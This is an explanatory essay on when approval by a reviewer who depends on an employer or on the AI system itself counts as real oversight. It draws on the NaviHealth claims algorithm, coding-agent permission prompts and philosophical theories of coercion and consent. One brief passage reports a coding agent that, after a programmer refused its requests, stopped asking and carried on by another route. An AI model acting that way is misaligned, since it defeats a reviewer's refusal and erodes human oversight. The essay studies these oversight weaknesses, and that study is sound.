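# When approval from a dependent human counts as real oversight of an AI system

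## What approval steps are for, and how reviewers come to depend

An approval step is a point at which an AI system's output or action takes effect only if a person, the reviewer, approves it. Approval steps are one form of human oversight, in which a person who can intervene supervises an AI system to prevent harm. An approval step puts the reviewer "in the loop." In the usual taxonomy, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in at exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

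An approval step formally gives a reviewer the power to block anything an AI system proposes. But many reviewers work for an organisation that would prefer them to approve, and many cannot judge an output without help from the system that produced it. This dependence raises the question of whether their approval still works as a check.

### Two reviewers at work

NaviHealth is an American company that manages nursing-home care for health insurers. The largest of those insurers, UnitedHealth Group, bought it in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former employees to reconstruct how its claims workers, called case managers, do their job. When an older patient leaves hospital for rehabilitation in a nursing home, the case manager enters the diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has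 eating with a spoon. An algorithm called nH Predict compares the patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates the length of stay. It estimated 17 days for one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The case manager either accepts the estimated end date and recommends that payment stop, or asks for more time. One of the company's physicians makes the final decision using records the case manager has assembled.

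UnitedHealth disputes part of this account, telling STAT that medical directors make decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria and that the tool is only a guide. If so, the prediction has no formal approval step, and the former employees are describing how the guide came to be used. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives their version some support. It quotes a 2022 presentation in which a care coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital, but this concerns where a patient goes, not when the stay ends.

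A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its own. Partway through a task, it may ask a programmer for permission to run a shell command, a line of text that instructs the computer directly. The programmer may or may not read the command before clicking. Such a command can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions.

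These prompts are getting rarer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August an automated classifier would vet the agent's actions in place of the user in new sessions on several plans. The prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Programmers are therefore left to approve actions mainly when the automation is stuck or a mistake would be serious, and approving without checking is risky in both cases.

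### What a yes is for

The most obvious purpose of an approval is to catch errors. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, defines oversight as a person monitoring and intervening to mitigate risk, which includes detecting malfunctions and inadequate outputs. For the case manager, that means noticing that 17 days is too short for this particular man.

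An approval can also authorise an act. An agent may be quite right that an old database should go, and the database is still not the agent's to delete. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people care about this separately from whether the work is any good. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. It had broken no permission. It had done things nobody asked for. (Authorising resembles consenting, except that a person who consents gives up a claim of their own, while a reviewer often decides about somebody else's.)

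Approval also assigns responsibility, so that the patient, the manager or the court knows whom to ask about a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that the behaviour should trace back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Otherwise, naming someone only gives others a person to blame. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

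An approval can easily serve some of these purposes without serving the others. A person who reads nothing can still give formal authorisation and put their name on file, but to catch errors a reviewer has to know something and act on it. Caught errors are also what researchers can count. Whether an approval works as oversight therefore depends mostly on the errors caught, and authority and responsibility matter mainly where they change what the reviewer catches.

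### Two kinds of dependence

A reviewer has employer dependence when a party that prefers approval controls the reviewer's pay, job or standing. That control can be fine-grained. Ross and Herman report that in 2022 NaviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected, and in 2023 within 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients as a group. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could use 101. A case manager who thought one patient needed an extra week would have to cut six days from the other nine patients' stays.

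Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal. The company answered that the target was one metric among several, that it did not apply the target to the care of individual patients, and that it judged nobody on that number alone. Even by the company's account, the target carried some weight, which is enough for employer dependence. The employer doesn't have to be acting in bad faith. Patients generally want to go home, and a longer stay carries a risk of infection, so an employer can prefer the predicted date for the patients' sake as well as for profit.

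The pressure need not involve money. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers could formally override the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers had the formal power to refuse but lacked safe refusal, meaning the ability to say no without a penalty and have that decision take effect.

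The last part of that definition matters on its own. Case managers at NaviHealth told STAT that physicians turned down most of their requests for longer stays. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. Users often want an agent to try another route, but this programmer could not tell whether the new one respected the refusal.

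The other kind is system dependence, in which the reviewer needs the AI system's information, skill or speed to do the job and so cannot easily judge the system independently. The clearest case is information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes that approval prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analysed.

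The case manager has the same trouble with a prediction. To judge whether 17 days is right, she would need to know who the 6 million earlier patients were and whether they got the right amount of care, and the company declined to describe the database in any detail. Skill and speed also matter. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produced. One NaviHealth case manager had 27 patients, and had 40 in a recent week.

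A tool may save reviewers time without weakening their review. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, when a UnitedHealthcare committee approved machine-assisted reviews of care requests in 2021, it heard that a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence and that the tool cut six to ten minutes from a review. That figure doesn't show whether reviewers would have spent those minutes searching through documents, which is safe to cut, or thinking about the patient, which is not.

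One person can have both kinds of dependence. The case manager has a target set from above and a caseload that nobody could work through without the algorithm. Programmers can be in the same position. One respondent to Wu and colleagues complained that the agent "adds so many lines of code per change" and that "we are very pressured to use it". A programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues, with three hours to deliver, said "I'm not going to read anything". The two kinds probably reinforce each other, since a programmer whose employer sets deadlines by the agent's pace cannot meet them without the agent. The survey evidence for a link is thin. Developers who more readily admitted to approving code they did not understand also felt more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (about 0.21), and a single round of self-reports cannot establish which came first.

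Both kinds of dependence are situations a reviewer is in, which makes them different from automation bias, a habit of judgement in which people follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence. The case manager who got the answer of 17 days was instantly sceptical of it, and so showed no automation bias, but still could not check the number or ignore the target.

### When a yes carries information

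Two numbers describe how well a reviewer catches errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer refuses. Both are necessary because a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. One reviewer refuses 80% of the harmful outputs and another refuses 10%. Both refuse 2% of the sound ones.

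| Invented reviewer | Harmful outputs refused | Sound outputs refused | Outputs approved | Harmful among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 20 (2.00%) |
| Catch rate 80% | 16 | about 20 | about 964 | 4 (0.41%) |
| Catch rate 10% | 2 | about 20 | about 978 | 18 (1.84%) |

An output approved by the reviewer with the 80% catch rate is about one-fifth as likely to be harmful as an unreviewed output. Approval from the other reviewer lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.84%, even though that reviewer had the same job and refused about 22 outputs.

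The general rule is short. If *p* is the share of outputs that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate, then the harmful share among approved outputs is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

When the catch rate *c* equals the false refusal rate *f*, the expression reduces to *p*. The reviewer then refuses harmful and sound outputs equally often, so approval carries no information, however many outputs the reviewer refuses. Approval becomes informative only when *c* exceeds *f*.

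The better reviewer approves 96.4% of outputs and the worse one 97.8%. With a false refusal rate of 2%, a reviewer who caught every harmful output would approve 96.0%, and one who caught none would approve 98.0%. Approval rates for the two extremes differ by only two percentage points because harmful outputs are rare.

That makes real approval rates hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may be true, but the company also says that most prompts are probably for routine commands, and 97% falls between the approval rates of the two invented reviewers. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can say no, though plans may simply give them more to object to. The EDPS cites a similar figure from Spain, where police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system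 that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate alone could come equally well from careful officers using a good tool or from officers who never check its recommendations.

Refusals are more informative. In the invented example, 16 of the better reviewer's roughly 36 refusals were of harmful outputs, compared with 2 of the worse reviewer's 22. But a third reviewer might be able to spot harmful outputs perfectly well and still refuse only the 2 most flagrant of the 20, and none of the sound ones. All of this reviewer's refusals would be correct, yet 18 of the 998 approved outputs, or 1.80%, would be harmful. An auditor who checked only the refusals would rate this reviewer the best of the three.

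*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes this difference with two terms from signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish a signal from noise. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two apart, and the criterion is how much evidence a person wants before acting. Accuracy and agreement figures do not separate sensitivity from the criterion. Plausibly, system dependence mostly lowers sensitivity, while employer dependence mostly raises the criterion for saying no. If so, better training and clearer prompts would help a reviewer who cannot see the problem but do little for one who sees it and keeps quiet.

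This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which outputs were harmful. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) stresses that often nobody does. For example, when a system selects candidates for job interviews, the "true" answer depends on whose idea of fairness the reviewer has to apply. A programmer who approves the deletion of the wrong database usually finds out soon, but the claims worker may wait a long time to learn whether a decision was harmful. In 2019 the NaviHealth algorithm gave Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, 16.6 days to recover, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. More than a year passed before a federal judge called that decision "at best, speculative", and until then anyone computing a catch rate would have had to guess whether to count it as harmful.

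## What theories and rules of consent say about agreement under dependence

Even when nobody can tell which outputs were harmful, an auditor can examine the conditions under which the reviewer approved them. Philosophers, research-ethics boards and data protection authorities have long examined consent in this way. They all have to decide when agreement counts if the person giving it depends on whoever is asking for it, and they disagree a good deal.

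In an invented case that illustrates the disagreements, Ruth works for a health insurer, where an AI system recommends dates on which to stop paying for patients' care. A date takes effect only if she approves it. Her manager tells her that she will get a bad rating at her annual appraisal if she refuses the next one, and she approves it.

### Threats and baselines

Most modern work on coercion goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another out of an act by announcing a consequence that makes the act less attractive than not doing it. The announcement has to be credible, and the other person has to give up the act at least partly to avoid the consequence. Ruth's manager meets all of these conditions and so has coerced her out of refusing.

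The same description would fit a manager who promised a bonus for approving, but Nozick did not think that ordinary offers coerce. A threat differs from an offer because it would leave the person worse off than some baseline. Nozick set the baseline at the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener's *Coercion* quotes Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer by the first baseline and a threat by the second. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the second, so the proposal is a threat.

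In most offices the two baselines give the same result for Ruth, because employers don't usually mark people down for doing their job, and they shouldn't. The results differ where a bad practice has become routine. Suppose the insurer gives nearly all its reviewers a bad rating every year to save on pay rises, and the manager offers to spare Ruth if she approves. Compared with what usually happens in that office, this is a favour. It counts as a threat only under the moral baseline, which compares it with how the insurer ought to treat her.

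Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book on coercion, used the moral baseline and added a second test. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener notes that such views are attractive partly because they distinguish an employer who demands sex under threat of dismissal from one who demands that employees do their work.

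So a lot depends on what Ruth's job is. If the insurer employs her to check the dates, her manager is penalising her for doing her job. But if her job description requires her to process dates promptly, the manager can call a refusal poor work and the warning ordinary management. Employers write job descriptions, so they have some power to turn a threat into a legitimate demand. Anyone who objects to this has to argue that Ruth also owes the check to someone else, such as the patient.

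Even then, the second test is hard for Ruth to pass, because one bad rating hardly leaves her without a reasonable choice. What counts as reasonable also depends on what giving in would involve. In Kiener's examples, a person might be entitled to damage a car to save an arm, but not to kill someone to save some flowers. So the more an approval would hurt a patient, the less entitled Ruth is to give in, and the less likely she is to count as coerced. That seems right for deciding whether to blame her, but it is a poor guide to whether her approval means anything, because the threat can still stop her from refusing the most dangerous dates.

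Other philosophers keep moral judgements out of the definition of coercion. Joel Feinberg measured coercion by how unwelcome a person finds the alternatives and how much pressure they put on her will. On his account, it doesn't matter whether the manager had any right to issue the warning, and a tempting enough bonus could coerce Ruth too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone terrified of a pat on the back would count as coerced by the threat of one. This is a problem for a theory of when to excuse people, but it matters less for oversight, because the harmful output still gets through if a trivial penalty stops a reviewer from refusing.

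### No acceptable alternative

According to Olsaretti (2004), in *The free market, force and choice*, a choice can be non-voluntary even when nobody coerces the person making it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* quotes her definition, which is that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells her example of Daisy, who lives in a city surrounded by desert. Daisy is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily because the journey would kill her. Wendy lives in a city with a fence she cannot get through. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

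Olsaretti doesn't fully explain what makes an alternative unacceptable, but one example is having to go without basic needs such as food or shelter, according to Bornschein (2022) in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*. Colburn also sets a threshold, at losses it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear. So Ruth approves voluntarily if a bad rating would only lose her a pay rise, because she has an acceptable alternative, but not if it would lose her a job she needs to pay the rent. Whether an approval is voluntary can therefore depend on the reviewer's savings, even when the same manager gives the same warning.

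Ruth's beliefs also matter. Colburn describes a bank manager who opens the safe at gunpoint without knowing that the gun is empty. The manager acts non-voluntarily, and so does Ruth if she wrongly thinks that one bad rating means dismissal. But if Ruth would have approved this date anyway because it looked right to her, her approval is voluntary, however bad the alternative was.

Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral reasons can make a choice non-voluntary. Colburn argues that only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, can do so. Otherwise, a swimmer who saves a drowning baby because doing anything else would be unacceptable would be acting non-voluntarily. Olsaretti replies, in a paper also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, that the moral character of the options should count. The disagreement matters for reviewers who work under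 a shared target. At NaviHealth, an extra week for one patient could mean fewer days for nine others, and a case manager who accepts the predicted date for the sake of those nine may not be protecting herself. Colburn would probably call her choice voluntary unless she treated the patients' well-being as her own, while Olsaretti might not.

Anthony de Jasay, in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that acceptability comes in degrees, while Olsaretti's account requires an option to be either acceptable or not. The objection is fair. If what Ruth would lose by refusing grows from a pay rise to her home, her approval is supposed to switch from voluntary to non-voluntary at some point, but no obvious fact about her determines where.

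### Power that nobody uses

If the manager had said nothing, there would be no coercion on Nozick's account, which requires a communicated claim. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) does cover this case. On his view, one person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices at will and nothing forces him to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a kindly master is therefore unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave's good fortune depends on the master's mood.

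Elizabeth Anderson applied a similar idea to workplaces in *Private Government* (2017). She argued that many American employers govern their workers without being accountable to them, and that the right to quit is not a sufficient remedy. She also called for legal limits on what employers may do and a say for workers in how employers run the workplace. By this standard, Ruth's manager dominates her if no one else can check her ratings and she cannot appeal them, even if the manager never threatens her.

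Joan McGregor's account of coercion partly agrees with this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker party depends on the stronger, and the stronger party can influence whether something seriously bad happens to the weaker and takes advantage of this. Unlike Pettit, McGregor requires the stronger party to use its power.

The accounts differ on four versions of Ruth's case. In all four, Ruth's job is to check dates, and nobody can check the manager's ratings.

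| Version of the case | Nozick | Wertheimer | Olsaretti | Pettit and Elizabeth Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth approves to avoid a bad rating that would cost her a pay rise | Coercion | A threat, but probably not coercion | Voluntary | Domination |
| Ruth approves to avoid a bad rating that would cost her the job that pays her rent | Coercion | Probably coercion, unless the approval would do serious harm | Non-voluntary | Domination |
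| The manager makes the threat, but Ruth approves only because the date looks right | No coercion | No coercion | Voluntary | Domination |
| The manager says nothing, but Ruth approves because she believes refusing would cost her the job that pays her rent | No coercion | No coercion | Non-voluntary | Domination |

The last column never changes because domination describes Ruth's position, not any particular answer she gives. This makes domination a useful test when designing an approval step, since the designer can find out who controls the ratings without knowing what anyone is thinking. It is less useful for reviewing approvals Ruth has already given, because it doesn't separate the honest ones from those she gave out of fear.

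Critics of Pettit reply that power that nobody is likely to use takes away little freedom. For oversight, the important question is whether unused power changes what reviewers say. John Stuart Mill gave a reason to think it can when he wrote in 1859 that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He made an exception for people who did not need others' good will. A reviewer who disguises her opinion approves an output she has noticed is harmful.

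### Subordinates as research subjects

Research ethics has to turn such theories into procedures, because researchers often recruit people who answer to someone else. American federal rules name groups that may be vulnerable to "coercion or undue influence". *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, 2009) points out that the rules don't define this phrase. At the time, the listed groups included prisoners, children and economically disadvantaged people, but not employees.

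Kipnis (2012), in *Vulnerability in Research Subjects*, proposes replacing such lists with questions about a person's circumstances. The first question relevant to Ruth is whether she is under the authority of people who may have their own interest in her taking part. Kipnis calls this juridic vulnerability, and his examples include soldiers under their officers and psychology students under their professors. He distinguishes it from deferential vulnerability, in which a person's readiness to go along with what others seem to want hides their reluctance. Deference doesn't require formal authority, since people may feel it towards a doctor in a white coat or friends who urge them to support a popular charity.

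Authority and deference call for different remedies. To address authority, Kipnis wants a procedure that insulates the person from the hierarchy. He cites a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments, which recommended keeping officers out of the sessions where researchers recruit soldiers and having an ombudsman there to stress that taking part is voluntary. For deference, he suggests care over who asks and how the conversation goes, even when nobody is applying pressure. A promise not to punish Ruth for refusing would help with the first problem, but might do little for a reviewer who finds it hard to contradict her manager.

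Kipnis's account also covers something close to system dependence. He counts people as cognitively vulnerable if they cannot get enough information, or cannot finish deliberating in the time they have. He interviewed patients and clinicians in a trial of a drug for preterm labour. Women had to decide whether to join a complex study during a crisis, with no time to learn what it involved. They were capable adults, but the situation kept them from using their capacities. A reviewer with 40 cases and a prediction she cannot inspect has a milder version of the same problem.

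Kipnis treats each of these vulnerabilities as a warning that ordinary safeguards may not be enough, not as a reason to forbid the research. Appelbaum and colleagues are more reluctant to find a problem. In their model, a decision is involuntary only if an external, intentional and illegitimate influence causes it. Poverty and workplace culture do not normally qualify, because nobody is using them to steer the particular decision. The model's defenders argue that if they did qualify, all poor people and all employees of academic medical centres would lose the right to decide about research for themselves.

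This model leads to different conclusions about Ruth again. Her manager's warning is external and intentional. If it is also illegitimate and moves her, her choice is involuntary, even when she stands to lose only a pay rise, because the model sets no minimum penalty. If the manager says nothing and Ruth merely fears a bad rating, her choice is voluntary in the legal sense. Appelbaum and colleagues still consider it ethically troubling because she is acting on a false belief. They would have somebody correct the belief before she decides, but that works only if she is wrong to fear a bad rating.

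One of the 88 research participants they interviewed was a 36-year-old man whose boss had suggested he join a study of substance abuse treatment. He felt pressured, and rated the pressure five out of ten for both importance and unfairness. He attributed half of his motivation to pleasing his boss and half to knowing he needed help, and he was extremely pleased to be in the study. It is hard to say whether his consent was voluntary, but easier to say that he was the right judge of whether the result suited him, which is not true of Ruth and her patients.

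Little evidence supports the rules. Appelbaum and colleagues found few studies, all using different methods, and knew of no research on whether having observers monitor the consent process helps. In one study of 30 prisoners, one said that somebody had threatened or forced him to take part, and all 30 felt that the final decision had been theirs. This is mildly reassuring about prisons, though people under authority may be cautious about what they tell researchers. The procedures for insulating subordinates are plausible, but the evidence does not show how much they change people's answers.

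### Employees and "freely given" consent

Consent at work is much more suspect under European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of several, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under the Regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, consent is not free if a person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment, and it should not be relied on where there is a clear imbalance between the parties.

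The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's national data protection authorities until 2018, applied this standard to employers in its Opinion 2/2017. It concluded that employees can almost never give, refuse or withdraw consent freely because they depend on the employer, so employers should use another legal basis except in unusual situations. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, reached the same conclusion in its Guidelines 05/2020. The Board considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse without fear or a real risk of harm, and it treats fear alone as enough to cause concern. Appelbaum and colleagues, by contrast, presume that a choice is voluntary until somebody shows that another person has deliberately and illegitimately influenced it.

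The Board allows exceptions. In its example, a film crew is going to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming and suffer no penalty. The consent of those who agree can therefore be valid. They still depend on the employer for their wages, but they can refuse safely because their wages don't depend on their answer.

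It helps that the employer in the example does not much care about the answer, since a refusal only means moving a few desks. At an approval step, a refusal may cost the employer money or delay a project, and offering the person an equivalent desk would not solve that.

In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined a business services company in the PwC group €150,000 for how it handled its employees' data. The company had given employees the impression that it was processing their data on the basis of consent, when it was relying on other grounds that it had not told them about. The authority found the processing unlawful, unfair and opaque, and objected that the company had shifted the burden of proving compliance onto the employees.

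An employer that cannot offer a free choice has to stop relying on consent and justify the processing on another basis, for which it remains answerable. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to approval steps. If an insurer cannot let Ruth refuse safely, it should not present her approval to patients or regulators as a safeguard, and it needs some other protection against bad dates. Otherwise, her approval mainly moves responsibility from the insurer to her.

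### What a reviewer's yes does that consent does not

Ruth is only partly consenting to something, though the comparison so far has treated her as if she fully were. Consent waives protections that belong to the person who gives it. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes rights that protect each person's body, property and life, and that valid consent can waive for a particular purpose. In Kipnis's example, you may take his lawnmower if he says you can, but his permission doesn't allow you to take his neighbour's.

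Ruth has authority to approve the date on the insurer's behalf, but the main interest at risk is the patient's care, which isn't hers to give up. By contrast, a programmer who lets a coding agent delete her own holiday photos is consenting in the full sense, and theories of consent apply to her directly. If the agent is about to delete customers' records, she is, like Ruth, approving a risk to interests that belong mainly to other people.

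Ruth's approval also has a different function from consent. Consent changes what is permissible, so taking the lawnmower was wrong only until the owner agreed. Ruth's approval does not make 17 days long enough for a shattered shoulder. At best it is evidence that 17 days is long enough, and evidence can be false even when someone gives it freely. A reviewer with a secure job and no targets can freely approve output she hasn't read, but her approval is worthless as a check. A frightened reviewer who approves everything will still be right whenever the output is sound.

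How much the freedom to refuse can improve oversight depends on how many harmful outputs the reviewer notices. Leaving aside harmful outputs she refuses by luck, her catch rate is the share of harmful outputs she notices multiplied by the share of those she refuses. A skilled reviewer who notices 80% of harmful outputs but dares to refuse only one in eight of those has a catch rate of 10%. An unskilled reviewer who notices 10% and refuses all of those has the same catch rate. Making refusal safe could raise the first reviewer's catch rate to 80%, but it would leave the second's at 10% because she already refuses every harmful output she notices.

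Informed consent requires understanding as well as freedom, but not the kind of understanding that would solve the second reviewer's problem. A patient can validly consent to an operation that she could not perform or evaluate, provided she grasps what is at stake for her. A reviewer who understands only that much about an AI system's output cannot catch its mistakes. Theories of oversight cover what else a reviewer needs to know.

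Several other features of consent theory also fit approval steps badly:

- Wertheimer and Olsaretti need a threshold, because they want to say whether a choice binds or excuses somebody. A catch rate needs none. A small penalty that makes Ruth refuse slightly less often does slightly more harm.
- The legitimacy of the pressure matters for blame but not for error. A well-meaning employer can silence a reviewer as well as a greedy one can.
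- Offers matter as much as threats. A bonus for approving leaves Ruth better off by any baseline and may change her answer just as much.
- Consent theorists worry mainly about a yes that somebody extracted, because a no leaves the person's protections in place. Pressure on a reviewer to refuse is also a problem. If Ruth's manager punished approvals instead, her false refusal rate would rise, and where the system was recommending treatment, patients would lose care they needed.

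The requirement that refusal be safe also applies to approval of an AI system, but for a different reason. Consent requires it out of respect for the person who might refuse, while an approval step requires it because a penalty for saying no removes refusals that other people rely on. The practical advice is much the same in both cases. Nobody who gains from a yes should be in the room or control the reviewer's rating, and the reviewer should know about these protections before she decides. The domination theorists' advice to look for unchecked power also helps identify reviewers whose answers deserve closer inspection.

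Ruth is more like a member of a research review board than a research subject, because she accepts or rejects risks to other people. Kipnis remarks in his paper that when these boards admit members with conflicts of interest, disinterested review "may be an illusion". A member's conflict of interest is a problem even if she votes voluntarily.

### The reply from ordinary jobs

One objection to this suspicion is that nearly everyone who works does so under economic pressure, and we generally treat their choices as valid. Kipnis accepts this. If a destitute job-seeker takes a good job at a decent wage, he thinks nobody should worry about whether the agreement was voluntary, even though the job-seeker had no other acceptable option. Similarly, a patient with a dangerous infection can consent to antibiotics and still owes the doctor's bill. In both cases, Kipnis would ask instead whether the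 terms are fair to the weaker party. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* likewise argues that practically all voluntary agreements come with conditions, and that people can choose voluntarily in circumstances they dislike.

Bornschein adds that the opposite view would hurt the people it aims to protect. If agreements made for want of an acceptable alternative did not bind, courts could not enforce contracts with the very poor, and fewer people would lend to them or do business with them. He is arguing against combining Olsaretti's account with libertarianism, so this doesn't refute her account, but it does show the harm that can follow from treating dependence as enough to cancel a choice. Oversight would have a similar problem, since hardly any organisation could staff an approval step with people who did not need their pay. Employed professionals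 also do sometimes refuse what their employers want.

The objection refutes the view that dependence on an employer is enough to make an approval void. But it shows only that Ruth made a valid agreement with the insurer when she took the job, perhaps including an agreement to let her manager rate her. It doesn't show that her yes to a particular date tells the patient anything. The fairness test doesn't show this either, because it considers only the two parties to the bargain. Ruth and the insurer could freely agree that she will approve nearly everything in return for good ratings and an easy day. Neither would be exploiting the other, but the patient, who had no part in the bargain, would be harmed.

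The objection has more force as a claim about responsibility. If Ruth is a competent adult who could have accepted a bad rating, she may well share the blame for an approval she knew was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holding people responsible can also change the behaviour of those who threaten them. If victims expect little excuse for giving in, they give in less often, and threats become less worthwhile. This suggests that the prospect of blame could help a reviewer resist her manager, though it could also leave her afraid of both. The manager's threat will often be stronger, because the manager rates her every year, while she will be blamed for a bad date only if somebody later discovers that it was bad and traces it to her.

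## Theories of what a reviewer needs in order to oversee

Ruth could be completely safe from her manager and still approve a harmful date because she had no way of telling that it was harmful. She could also recognise it and refuse it, only to find that payment stopped anyway. Theories of oversight try to list everything a reviewer needs in order to prevent harm. Much later work builds on a list by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

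- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. With a factory robot this may require a stop button, while with a tool that assesses university applicants it may be enough that the person can disregard its recommendation.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
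- Fitting intentions are intentions suited to the role. The person wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other considerations.

The first three are also the authors' conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The definitions rely on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which are deliberately vague because different jobs demand different amounts of knowledge and power. But whenever a reviewer misses a harmful output, one can conclude that her knowledge or self-control was insufficient, so hardly any result could count against the account. It is more useful as a checklist for identifying what a reviewer lacks than for predicting whether she will succeed.

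Dependence on the system mostly reduces a reviewer's epistemic access, though time pressure can also remove causal power, for example when the reviewer has only a split second to override an output. Exhaustion weakens self-control. It is less clear which of these requirements dependence on an employer affects.

### Does fear take away the power to refuse?

Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Examples include pressing a broken stop button or taking an action that the workplace disregards by default. An option can be unattractive and still be real. In their example, an operator could halt a whole production line for fun but has a good reason not to.

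By this test, Ruth still has causal power despite her fear of dismissal. If she refuses a date, it does not take effect, whatever happens to her afterwards. She probably keeps her self-control too. Sterz and colleagues understand self-control as "guidance control", which in philosophy roughly means acting through one's own capacity to respond to reasons. The threat gives Ruth a reason, and she responds to it. She would lose this kind of control only if panic stopped her weighing reasons at all.

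The remaining condition is fitting intentions. Ruth may care about the patient as much as ever, but her role requires her to give the patient's risk suitable weight, and she now gives more weight to paying her rent. Fear therefore makes her an ineffective overseer, but she is still morally responsible for what she approves. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, so the manager can be responsible too. Olsaretti would call Ruth's approval non-voluntary if she would lose a job she needs by refusing.

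Safe refusal therefore protects two of the four conditions. Penalizing reviewers for refusing damages their intentions, and reviewers whose refusals change nothing lack causal power. NaviHealth's case managers seem to have had both problems.

The two problems can also merge. Suppose the manager dismisses Ruth for refusing to approve a date, and a more willing colleague approves it that afternoon. Ruth's refusal has delayed the harm by only a few hours. If she can foresee this, her option to refuse was close to a sham from the start. A reviewer's causal power therefore depends on how the employer responds to a refusal, as well as on whether the button works.

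An employer can discourage refusals without threatening anyone. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output through because she thinks she could not explain her doubts well enough. Having to justify decisions could also make her more attentive, and experiments on accountability test which effect is stronger. But if only overrides need a report, approving is always less work. An employer could avoid this by asking reviewers to justify a random sample of their decisions, including both approvals and refusals.

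### Measuring ability and willingness separately

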